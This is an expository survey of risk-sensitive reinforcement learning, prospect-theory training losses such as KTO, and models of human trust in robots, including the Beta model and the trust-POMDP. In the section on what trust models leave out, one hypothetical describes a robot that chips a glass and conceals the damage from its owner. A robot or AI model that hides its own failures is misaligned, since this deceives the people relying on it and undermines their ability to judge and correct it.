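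The last condition excludes some common behaviour. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, students typically treated a 5% chance of losing \$100 as equivalent to a sure loss of \$8, and a 95% chance as equivalent to a sure loss of \$84. If both gambles depend on the same draw, so that exactly one of them loses, someone who holds both is certain to lose \$100. A coherent measure can't assign them risks of only \$8 and \$84, which total less than \$100, so the family can't reproduce these answers. This is a drawback for predicting people, but it matters less for adopting their attitudes, since few people would want a machine to copy that inconsistency.

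### Inferring a driver's risk envelope

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward or cost function from their behaviour, usually assuming that they care only about averages. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) instead assume that people minimise some coherent risk measure, and infer its risk envelope.

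Suppose someone accepts the gamble above when they could have had 0. If $q$ is the highest probability of the loss in their envelope, they value the gamble at $10 - 110q$, so $q$ can be at most 1/11, or about 9%. The algorithm starts with every possible distribution and removes those that a choice rules out. A refusal removes nothing here, because it only shows that the envelope extends to 9% or beyond. Choices from a continuous range, such as how hard to brake, give the algorithm more information, because the chosen value has to be the best one for the driver's worst case. In a simulation with three possible disturbances and a decision-maker who never made mistakes, the algorithm closely recovered the envelope from about 20 choices.

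Real drivers plan several moves ahead, and the algorithm can't observe what they would have done if the other car had behaved differently. For driving, Singh and colleagues therefore simplify the envelope to a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. They fit these limits and the cost function's weights jointly, using the noisy-rational formula to allow for drivers' mistakes.

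Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car did nothing, accelerated or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Singh and colleagues fitted their risk-sensitive model to about a minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. They compared it with a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten people, with errors 2.6% to 22% lower. The improvement was largest for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind and smallest for one who stayed about three behind.

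For the cautious participant, the fitted envelope put the probability that the leading car would slow down at roughly 0.5 to 0.85, but the true probability was 0.3. Singh and colleagues attribute some of this range to overfitting. The participant may have misjudged the leading car, but someone who knew the true odds and deliberately planned for bad luck could have driven the same way. Someone who minded collisions more could have too, because the decision depends on the probability of a collision multiplied by its cost. Singh and colleagues argue that a change in costs can't explain the better predictions, because both models gave this participant very similar cost weights. However, the weight on getting too close was twice as high in the risk-sensitive model.

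An automated car that adopted this envelope might be respecting a preference or copying an error, and researchers can't determine which from the driving data. They could find out by telling the participant how often the leading car slows down and checking whether the gap shrinks.

### Maximising a prospect-theory value

An agent can also directly maximise the prospect-theory value of its total return. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) developed a method for this, CPT-RL, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*. With the 1992 medians, the policy that returns 10 or −100 has a value of −8.4, so this agent would also prefer a certain 0.

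Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman recursion, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. This allows an algorithm to build the best plan out of the best continuations. Once people's distortion of probabilities enters the objective, the best plan may not contain the best continuation. Suppose a robot has an even chance of getting through a first stage. If it succeeds, it can take 50 points for certain or accept an even chance of 100. The 1992 medians give these values:

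| Plan | Value at the start | Value after the first stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble for 100 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| Take the 50 | 13.2 | 31.3 |

At the start, the 100 points have a probability of 25%, which gets a weight of 0.29. After the first stage, their probability is 50%, but the weight is only 0.42. The best plan at the start is therefore to gamble, while the recursion would choose to take the 50. (Singh and colleagues apply their risk measure afresh at every stage, which makes the recursion work again, but the result generally differs from the risk of the total cost.)

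Prashanth and colleagues instead evaluate whole policies. They run a policy for many episodes, sort the returns and apply prospect theory's rank-based weights. The method needs many episodes because a small error in estimating how often a rare outcome occurs can change its weight a lot. Under their guarantee, halving the permitted error normally requires four times as many episodes, but about ten times as many with the 1992 weights.

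To improve the policy, they change all its parameters $\theta$ at once by a small amount $\delta$ in random directions $\Delta$, and then by the same amount in the opposite directions. The estimated slope for parameter $k$ is

$$g_k = \frac{C(\theta + \delta\Delta) - C(\theta - \delta\Delta)}{2\delta\Delta_k}$$

where $C$ is the estimated prospect-theory value and each $\Delta_k$ can be $+1$ or $-1$. Two batches of episodes therefore give a slope for every parameter, however many there are. But a single difference in value has to stand in for the effects of all the parameters, so the estimate is noisy. Prashanth and colleagues tried the method on simulated traffic lights, which needed only a simple policy.

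Markowitz and colleagues first train a neural-network policy on average reward, then freeze every layer except the last and retrain that layer on the prospect-theory value. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to cross a crowd of pedestrians who couldn't see it. The robot earned up to 1 point for progress towards its goal and lost 0.02 points per time step, and an episode ended if it hit someone. The retrained robot had fewer bad outcomes than the one trained only on average reward, and its best outcomes were only slightly worse. It moved more deliberately and got further before colliding.

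But the robot's only loss from a collision was the progress it could still have made. Pedestrians would bear most of the harm, which the objective doesn't include. Making the robot more cautious about its own score protects pedestrians only to the extent that collisions lower that score.

An agent that follows all of prospect theory will also gamble to avoid likely losses, as most people in the 1992 study did. Few passengers would approve of an automated car doing this when it was running late. *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* trains groups of agents with prospect-theory objectives that range from risk-seeking to loss-averse. If such agents represent people in a simulation, they should also reproduce people's errors.

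### Learning from single labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use prospect theory to train language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs no comparisons, only a label for each reply that marks it as desirable or undesirable. The implied reward of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is how much more likely training has made it:

$$r = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

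$\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between them, which equals the average implied reward of the replies that the model now gives. The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v$ over the labelled replies, where

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

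The function $\sigma$ is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1, as in OHP-RL's gate. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable labels count, $\lambda_y$ is the weight that applies to a given reply, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, a reply with $r = 10$ and $z_0 = 2$ has a loss of 0.31 if it is desirable and 0.69 if it is undesirable. If training raised the implied reward of all replies equally, $z_0$ would rise too and the loss on desirable replies would not improve.

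This loss keeps only two features of prospect theory, a reference point and diminishing sensitivity on either side of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out the distortion of probabilities because people don't see a language model's probabilities. They also replace the power function with $\sigma$, which is numerically more stable. By default the two weights are equal, so there is no loss aversion. After correcting for unequal numbers of labels, they recommend giving desirable replies up to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. For tasks such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest that more weight on undesirable replies may work better.

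Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. For KTO, they split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable reply. Some results for a model with seven billion parameters, in percent:

| Training | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
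| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with only one reply per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with diminishing sensitivity for gains only | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with no diminishing sensitivity | 42.0 | 6.1 |

KTO led DPO by less than a point on two other benchmarks. In chat tests judged by GPT-4, using models that had no prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better for two of three Llama models, but the methods did not differ significantly for the older Pythia models. With KTO, one Llama model still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable replies and increased the weight of the rest.

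The shape of the value function clearly matters, but these results don't show that it describes how people value outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". In the experiment in the table, the feedback was synthetic, and whether an answer to a maths problem is right doesn't depend on people's attitude to losses.

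A simpler explanation is that the S-shape limits the effect of bad labels. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply whose implied reward is 50 away from the reference point has less than 3% of the influence on training that it would have at the reference point. If a reply labelled desirable has an implied reward far below the reference point, the label may well be wrong, and KTO gives it little weight. KTO also gives little weight to correct labels that are hard to learn, so Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better on comparisons with few errors and contradictions.

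They also prove that when raters disagree, DPO can favour the reply that the minority prefers, whereas KTO with equal weights shifts probability towards the majority's choice. This problem with DPO is rare unless raters are almost evenly split. With a 60% majority and $\beta = 0.1$, it occurs only if the starting model favours the minority's reply by more than 58 to 1.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends KTO to image-generating diffusion models, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. *MR-Align* describes KTO as robust when one kind of label far outnumbers the other, which fits the original experiments with discarded data. These uses suggest that the loss is practical, but they are weak evidence that it beats the alternatives, and they don't test its account of human judgement.

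### When some of the feedback is false

False feedback can do more damage when an agent concentrates on its worst cases. With $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR gives a bad outcome up to ten times its normal weight, so an error in the estimated reward for that outcome also counts up to ten times as much. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, preprint, September 2026) studies how to limit this damage.

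In Ni and Lai's setting, the agent acts for one episode, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference episode. An adversary sees the honest answer and may reverse it, up to $C$ times in $K$ episodes. Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that honest answers follow a known formula, such as the noisy-rational one. They also assume that the agent knows an upper limit on $C$ and can compute the best plan exactly. The agent's objective is the CVaR of the whole episode's reward, for which the ordinary Bellman recursion again fails. For a fixed threshold $b$, however, the CVaR formula contains only an ordinary average of the shortfall below $b$. The agent can therefore add the remaining distance to the threshold to the state, use the recursion, and then search for the best threshold.

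A false answer distorts the reward estimate most when it concerns a combination of features about which the agent knows little. The algorithm therefore gives such comparisons less weight, and sets the weight before it sees the answer. It also widens the range of reward functions that it considers plausible, to allow for $C$ false answers, and acts on the most favourable function in that range. With high probability, the total CVaR it loses compared with the best policy, called the regret, grows no faster than

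$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is the smallest amount by which a difference in reward affects the answers. If $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.2, the first term grows by a factor of 2.2 and the second, which comes from false answers, by a factor of 5. If $C$ stays fixed, the average loss per episode approaches zero. But if a constant share of the answers is false, even 1%, the second term grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer guarantees that the agent approaches the best policy. When the agent also has to learn how its actions affect the world, the bound gains another term that grows with $1/\alpha$.

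Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small synthetic problem with nine options, four possible outcomes and simulated answers. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20 reversed answers in 6,000 episodes, its regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A third version, which ignored the possibility of false answers, sometimes had lower regret than the protected versions, so protection can increase regret in problems this mild. But when 80 answers were false, the third version's range of plausible reward functions did not contain the true one for the whole run in any trial.

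The guarantee covers mistakes as well as sabotage, provided there are few of them. Raters who miss the same persuasive error 60% of the time would soon exceed any small limit. The agent learns from people which outcomes are better, but the designer chooses $\alpha$, which sets how cautious the agent is.

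## Measuring trust and modelling how it changes

In the examples so far, the person at the table either trusted or doubted the robot throughout. In practice, someone who sees the robot break a glass will probably trust it less afterwards. A trust dynamics model describes how trust changes after each success or failure of the agent. To fit or test such a model, researchers have to measure trust, which they can only do indirectly because trust is an attitude.

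### Questionnaires, behaviour and body signals

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. A widely used questionnaire by the psychologist Bonnie Muir has four items: how well the person can predict the machine's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall.

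A questionnaire measures trust only at the moment someone fills it in, and an operator in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre has no time for one. The answers are also hard to treat as numbers because, as Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, the distance between neighbouring points on a rating scale may vary along the scale and from person to person. Questionnaires also differ in the questions they contain. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had people rate whether a system performs reliably, whether its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it is easy to follow. Someone could agree with all of this and still not want to depend on the system.

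Researchers can measure trust without interrupting people by observing their reliance, for example by counting how often they accept a system's wrong answers. But reliance depends on workload and self-confidence as well as trust, as Lee and See warned. It is also a coarse measure. A person who gives the robot an 80% chance of success with the wine glass should behave the same way as one who gives it 99%, because both estimates are above the 75% threshold.

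Body signals can be measured continuously and need no decision from the person. The most common is skin conductance, which rises when someone sweats slightly. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) treats skin conductance as a sign of arousal and interprets it, along with blink rate and facial temperature, as reflecting workload and stress. People can be aroused because they distrust a robot or because the task is hard. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) uses the same three signals to compute a workload index and also combines physiological features with task performance to estimate trust, so a change in workload could be mistaken for a change in trust.

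Some experiments make trust and workload especially hard to separate. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction* (Garcia Cardenas and Tapus, 2025), people steered a robot remotely with limited feedback, with spoken guidance from an AI system, or with guidance and a live visualisation. Limited feedback reduced trust and increased cognitive load, so a signal that responded only to load would still have predicted trust. *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used three levels of difficulty in a construction task to produce different levels of trust. Its model combined heart, skin and muscle signals with performance, and sorted trust into three levels with over 81% accuracy and into seven with 74.3%. But harder construction work may also strain the heart and muscles, so the signals may partly reflect exertion. A better test would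 keep the person's task the same and change only how reliable the robot is.

### From a time series to a hidden variable

Lee and Moray proposed an early model of trust dynamics in 1992. According to Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, it computes current trust from previous trust, task performance and whether the automation has failed. A simplified version is

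$$T_n = \phi\,T_{n-1} + a P_n - b F_n$$

where $T_n$ is trust after task $n$, $P_n$ is performance, and $F_n$ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise. With $\phi = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, a failure lowers trust by 0.1 immediately, and this effect shrinks to 0.08 after the next task and to about 0.01 after ten. The immediate drop is the same for a newcomer and for someone who has worked with the machine for a year. A linear rule can also predict trust below 0 or above 1, so the researcher has to cut off the excess. Chen and colleagues use a linear rule with random noise in their trust-POMDP.

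If such a model starts with the wrong level of trust, the person's behaviour could help correct it. Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, 2015) makes this correction by treating trust as a hidden variable in a dynamic Bayesian network, which specifies how the variables at one time step affect each other and those at the next. The robot's performance shifts the estimate of trust, and the person's behaviour then corrects it. This resembles the belief update in a POMDP. If the robot succeeds but the person takes over anyway, the model can lower its estimate of trust below the level expected from the robot's record.

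### The Beta model

Guo and Yang based their model on three findings from earlier experiments. Trust depends strongly on its level a moment earlier (continuity), failures usually change it more than successes (negativity bias), and it settles as someone gains experience with the same robot (stabilisation).

They represent trust $t_n$ before task $n$ as a random number between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$, represent the person's accumulated good and bad experience with the robot. In the notation of Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, the update is

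$$(\alpha_{n+1},\,\beta_{n+1}) = \big(\alpha_n + w^s p_n,\;\; \beta_n + w^f(1-p_n)\big)$$

and expected trust is $\alpha_n/(\alpha_n+\beta_n)$. The performance $p_n$ is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and something in between for a partial success. A success therefore adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$. With $w^s = 10$ and $w^f = 20$:

| Experience so far $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Trust | After a success | After a failure |
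|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 50) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| (1000, 500) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The update can be written in terms of trust itself, with $D = \alpha + \beta$ as the total experience. A success closes a fraction $w^s/(D+w^s)$ of the gap between current trust and 1, and a failure removes a fraction $w^f/(D+w^f)$ of current trust. Each new value starts from the old one, which gives continuity. Trust also stabilises as $D$ grows, since a failure removes 12% of trust when $D = 150$ but only 1.3% when $D = 1500$.

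In this model, negativity bias comes from both the larger weight on failures and the person's current level of trust. In the first row, a failure changes trust almost four times as much as a success. If both weights were 10, it would still change trust twice as much, because a person at 0.67 has more trust to lose than to gain. For the same reason, with weights of 10 for success and 20 for failure, the bias reverses once trust is below about a third. Guo and Yang note this condition, and it seems reasonable that someone who expects a robot to fail would be more impressed when it succeeds.

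If the robot succeeds on a constant share $r$ of tasks, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

For a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, this value is 0.67 with the weights used here. It would equal the robot's true reliability only if the two weights were the same. If we treat trust as the person's estimate of the chance of success, this person would keep taking the wine glass from the robot, however much experience they had, because 0.67 is below the threshold of 0.75. But a trust rating need not be an estimate of probability, and a person could rate their trust at 0.67 while knowing that the robot succeeds 80% of the time.

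Stabilisation also makes the model slow to respond when a robot breaks. Starting from (100, 50), three failures in a row bring trust below 0.5. Starting from (1000, 500), it takes 26, and most people would presumably give up on the robot long before that. Guo and Yang assume that a robot's ability is constant, which fits poorly with robots that learn, since their ability is supposed to change.

### How well the models predict

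Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on data from 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, helped by an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang fitted $w^s$, $w^f$ and the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. They used the other 38 people's data to estimate, before fitting, which parameter values were plausible.

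The Beta model's root-mean-square error averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, Guo and Yang restricted all three models to the robot's performance, so OPTIMo couldn't use the behaviour it was designed to learn from. The Beta model was also less accurate when people reported their trust less often. Its error was 0.059 when they reported it every second trial and 0.085 when they reported it every 25th. Since most people's trust settled down, repeating their last rating might have predicted the next ones fairly well, but Guo and Yang did not include this method in their comparison.

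Dagdanov and colleagues' successor to the Beta model updates its estimate of trust during a task rather than after the result. A person first demonstrates the task by moving the robot's arm, and the system learns a reward function from these demonstrations. It then treats the reward at each of 20 steps as a small success or failure. The researchers tested the model on one person, a 25-year-old man with technical experience, while a robot carried a tile past an obstacle. He rated his trust after each run, and they converted his ratings to percentages.

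| Test run | Reported trust | Error, success-or-failure model | Error, step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate distrust | 5.6 points | 9.3 points |
| 2 | Moderate distrust | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | High distrust | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | High distrust | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | High distrust | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The step-by-step model was more accurate in the last three runs. But the older model's large errors were still less than one step on the rating scale, because the researchers converted "moderate distrust" to 30% and "high distrust" to 10%. The estimates within each run are also unverified. In the first run, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% and then rose to 21%, but the participant gave only one rating, at the end. The study shows that the method can run on a real robot, but with one participant it can't show how well the method predicts trust in people generally.

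*Using a Bayesian Network to Predict User Trust in Teleoperation Robots* (Cárdenas and Tapus, 2025) reports a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.84 for a model that predicts users' trust in remotely operated robots from body signals and task performance. Precision is the share of the model's assignments to a trust level that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases of that level that it finds. The reported F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.79. For a single trust level, that precision and recall would give an F1 score of 0.88, so the reported scores may be averages over levels that the model predicts unequally well. These scores cannot be compared directly with Guo and Yang's error of 0.072, because they measure how well the model sorts trust into levels, while the error measures how far a prediction is from a rating.

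All these tests cover short periods; Guo and Yang's participants finished in about an hour. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* instead uses ratings that 53 people gave over several weeks of a visual search task. Its best model, a decision tree with ten inputs, explained 65% of the variation in ratings held back for testing. The inputs mostly concerned delayed feedback, which the Beta model doesn't handle because it assumes people see the result of each task immediately.

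### What the models leave out

Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust in line with the three properties, "oscillators" had trust that kept fluctuating, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. The model can represent a disbeliever with a large starting $\beta$, but no choice of weights keeps trust fluctuating strongly forever. One of the two measures used for sorting was the model's prediction error, so "oscillator" partly means a person whose trust the model predicts badly.

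People also differ in how much they trust a robot before they meet it. In *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad distinguish a general tendency to trust, which varies with culture, age and personality, from trust that depends on the situation and from trust learned through experience. The Beta model represents everything that precedes the first task by the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

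Another limitation is that the order of events has no lasting effect. If trust starts at (100, 50), a robot that fails the first of ten tasks and one that fails the last both end up with a trust of 0.73. An early failure causes a larger drop at the time, 0.08 instead of 0.06, but the model can't represent a lasting bad first impression. The step-by-step model lets old experience fade, so early failures matter less. Evidence on how people respond is mixed. Alzahrani and colleagues describe an experiment with a home robot in which errors at the beginning and errors at the end were both associated with a loss of trust.

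A person may also trust a robot with bottles but not with a car. The Beta model keeps one running total, so a hundred cleared bottles would raise its estimate of trust for any task. According to the reward-shaping paper by Guo and colleagues, Soh and colleagues developed a Bayesian model that predicts a separate level of trust for each task. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams in which people also adjust their trust after hearing how much a teammate trusts the robot. It assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number.

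A single number also doesn't show why someone trusts a robot. They may consider its ability, its benevolence (whether it acts in their interest) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles such as honesty). Alzahrani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a trust game with either a person or a small humanoid robot that violated one of these expectations. People were less forgiving of the robot's performance errors than of a human partner's, and also judged it more negatively for the other violations. The Beta model can't represent these distinctions. If a robot chips a glass while clearing it and conceals the damage, the model records a success as long as nobody notices. If the owner finds out, the model can record a failure, but not that she now doubts what the robot tells her.

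Nor does the model include what a failure costs. A dropped bottle and a broken wine glass both have a performance of 0 and lower trust equally, although one does no harm. Alzahrani and colleagues include perceived risk in a model with the form

$$T(t+1) = T(t) + \gamma\,\big(E(t) - T(t)\big)$$

Here $E(t)$ is the person's latest experience and $\gamma$ sets how far trust moves towards it. In an earlier version of the model, experience depended only on the person's decisions about control and on how well they thought the robot had performed. Questionnaire ratings did not predict that version's trust score. The revised version adds perceived risk and people's dislike of unknown odds. In a study where people played four sessions of a game with a robot, questionnaire ratings did predict the revised score. Several things changed between the versions, so the improvement can't be credited to perceived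 risk alone.

### How giving feedback affects trust

A person who teaches a robot also spends time noticing and correcting its errors. In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues tested whether this affects the person's trust. They showed 153 people 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, and 18 of the images contained errors. Some participants only said whether each image was right. Others also corrected the boxes and believed that the system would learn from their corrections. The researchers had prepared all the images in advance, so that accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same across three rounds regardless of what participants did.

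Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose. Whether participants made corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. But the participants who made corrections also believed they were training the system, so the study couldn't separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of that belief.

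Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system was learning. Their first experiment kept accuracy at 80% and had four groups, one for each combination of the two factors. According to the abstract, corrections lowered trust, but the detailed results for the 107 participants show no significant effect of either factor on trust. Participants who made corrections did have a worse impression of how the system had changed over time. The data for two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so the experiment is not an independent replication of it.

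In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system classified passages from history and computer science textbooks and highlighted the words that had mattered most. Some participants gave feedback by changing which words were highlighted, which is partly a matter of opinion. This had no significant effect on trust either. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people resent correcting obvious errors but see subjective feedback as a way to make a system think more like them. This may be true, but the text system also explained its answers, and the new image experiment also found no significant effect on trust, so the two sets of results do not contrast.

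The claim that corrections reduce trust therefore rests mainly on the 2020 study. If the effect is real, an operator who corrects a robot will trust it less than a bystander who sees the same successes and failures. A Beta model fitted to bystanders would then overestimate the operator's trust, unless it gave more weight to the failures the operator had to correct.

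## Planning with an estimate of trust

A robot can use an estimate of someone's trust to decide what to do next, such as when to reach for the wine glass while clearing the table. The trust-POMDP of Chen and colleagues finds the best order for clearing the objects by combining a trust dynamics model with a trust-behaviour model, which describes how a person's reliance depends on their trust.

### The steps of the trust-POMDP

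Whether a person lets the robot take the glass could depend on everything the robot has done so far, and planning for every possible history quickly becomes infeasible. Chen and colleagues assume that one number, the person's current trust, sums up this history. The state then consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't. With five objects and seven levels of trust, there are $32 \times 7 = 224$ states.

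After each step, trust $T$ changes according to a linear rule with Gaussian noise:

$$T_{n+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e T_n + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

The outcome $e$ records which object the robot reached for and whether it succeeded, failed or had the object taken by the person. Each outcome has its own coefficients. A success with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1.4$, for example, would on average raise trust from 3 to 3.8 and leave a trust of 7 unchanged.

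Chen and colleagues fitted the coefficients to data from 222 online participants who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and answered Muir's questionnaire after every object. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in the other it usually failed. Successes raised trust, especially when it was low, and failures lowered it, especially when it was high. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

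The trust-behaviour model has two stages. Trust first determines $b$, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a particular object $j$:

$$b_j = S(\gamma_j T + \eta_j), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The person then compares the expected reward of letting the robot continue with the reward of intervening, which is 0. Under the noisy-rational formula with a coefficient of 1, they let the robot continue with probability $S(12b-9)$ for the glass, $S(6b-4)$ for the fish can and $S(b)$ for a bottle.

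These probabilities also tell the robot what a person's choice reveals. If $B(T)$ is the robot's belief about trust before a step and $a_H$ is what the person did, the new belief is

$$B'(T') \propto \sum_T P(T' \mid T, e)\, P(a_H \mid T)\, B(T)$$

rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose again that a person is equally likely to be trusting ($b = 0.9$) or doubtful ($b = 0.6$). The robot reaches for the can and the person stays put, which has a probability of 0.80 for a trusting person and 0.40 for a doubtful one. The robot's belief that the person is trusting rises to 0.67. If the robot then clears the can, and one doubtful person in three becomes trusting at the sight of it, the belief rises again to 0.78. If the person had taken the can instead, the belief would have fallen to 0.25.

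The robot's belief about trust can take infinitely many values, so no program can list the best action for each. Chen and colleagues use SARSOP, a solver that concentrates on the beliefs a robot could reach by acting well and ignores most of the others. The robot uses the resulting policy to choose which object to reach for next, based on the objects left on the table and its current belief about trust.

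### Why the robot starts with the bottles

For a robot that never drops anything, the benefit of waiting for trust to grow varies widely. The table compares a person who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of success with the same person after their estimate has risen to 90%.

| Object | Lets the robot continue at $b=0.6$ | At $b=0.9$ | Expected points gained by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
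| Fish can | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wine glass | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.15 |

Taking the bottles early therefore has almost no downside, and each success makes the person more likely to let the robot take the can and the glass later.

The table also shows a flaw in the formula. At $b = 0.9$, the person is more likely to let the robot take the glass than a bottle, and even someone certain of success would take a bottle away 27% of the time. The formula predicts frequent mistakes when only 1 point is at stake, but these mistakes hardly affect the best order because the stakes are so small.

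### When a distrustful person ignores advice

At the table, a person who doesn't trust the robot can only pick up the object themselves. If the robot gives advice instead, the trust-behaviour model also has to specify what people do when they reject it. In the disuse model, a distrustful person falls back on their own judgement. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, contrast this with people who do the opposite of what the robot recommends. With expected trust $t$ between 0 and 1, taken from the Beta model, their version of the disuse model is

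$$P(a) = t\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a_R\} + (1-t)\,\pi_{\text{own}}(a)$$

where $a_R$ is the recommended action and $\pi_{\text{own}}$ is what the person would do without advice.

In the simulation, a robot and a person search a town for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. The person also has an earlier, less accurate report of the danger. A person who ignores the robot wears the gear with a probability equal to the danger in that report. If trust, the probability of following the robot, is 0.6, the report gives a danger of 0.3, and the robot recommends the gear, then the person wears the gear with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$.

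Under this model, following advice is good evidence of trust only if the person would otherwise have acted differently. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to trust levels of 0.9 and 0.3, and the person puts on the gear as recommended. If the reported danger was 0.1, the probability of the higher trust level rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If the reported danger was 0.9, the probability rises only to 0.52, because even a distrustful person would probably have worn the gear.

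### The two experiments

Chen and colleagues compared their policy with one that assumed fixed intervention rates for each object. The robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, while the trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In both conditions, the robot succeeded whenever the person let it continue. It was never given anyone's questionnaire answers. Online participants watched videos, and those in the laboratory worked with a real robot arm.

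| | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in interventions, fish can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions, wine glass | 31% | 71% |
| Test on total reward | $F(1,199)=7.81$, $p=0.006$ | $F(1,18)=11.22$, $p=0.004$ |

The reductions are relative to the robot that ignored trust, which earned significantly less total reward in both experiments. The $F$ statistics imply that the choice of policy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in reward online, compared with 38% in the laboratory. The laboratory figure is very uncertain because each group had ten people.

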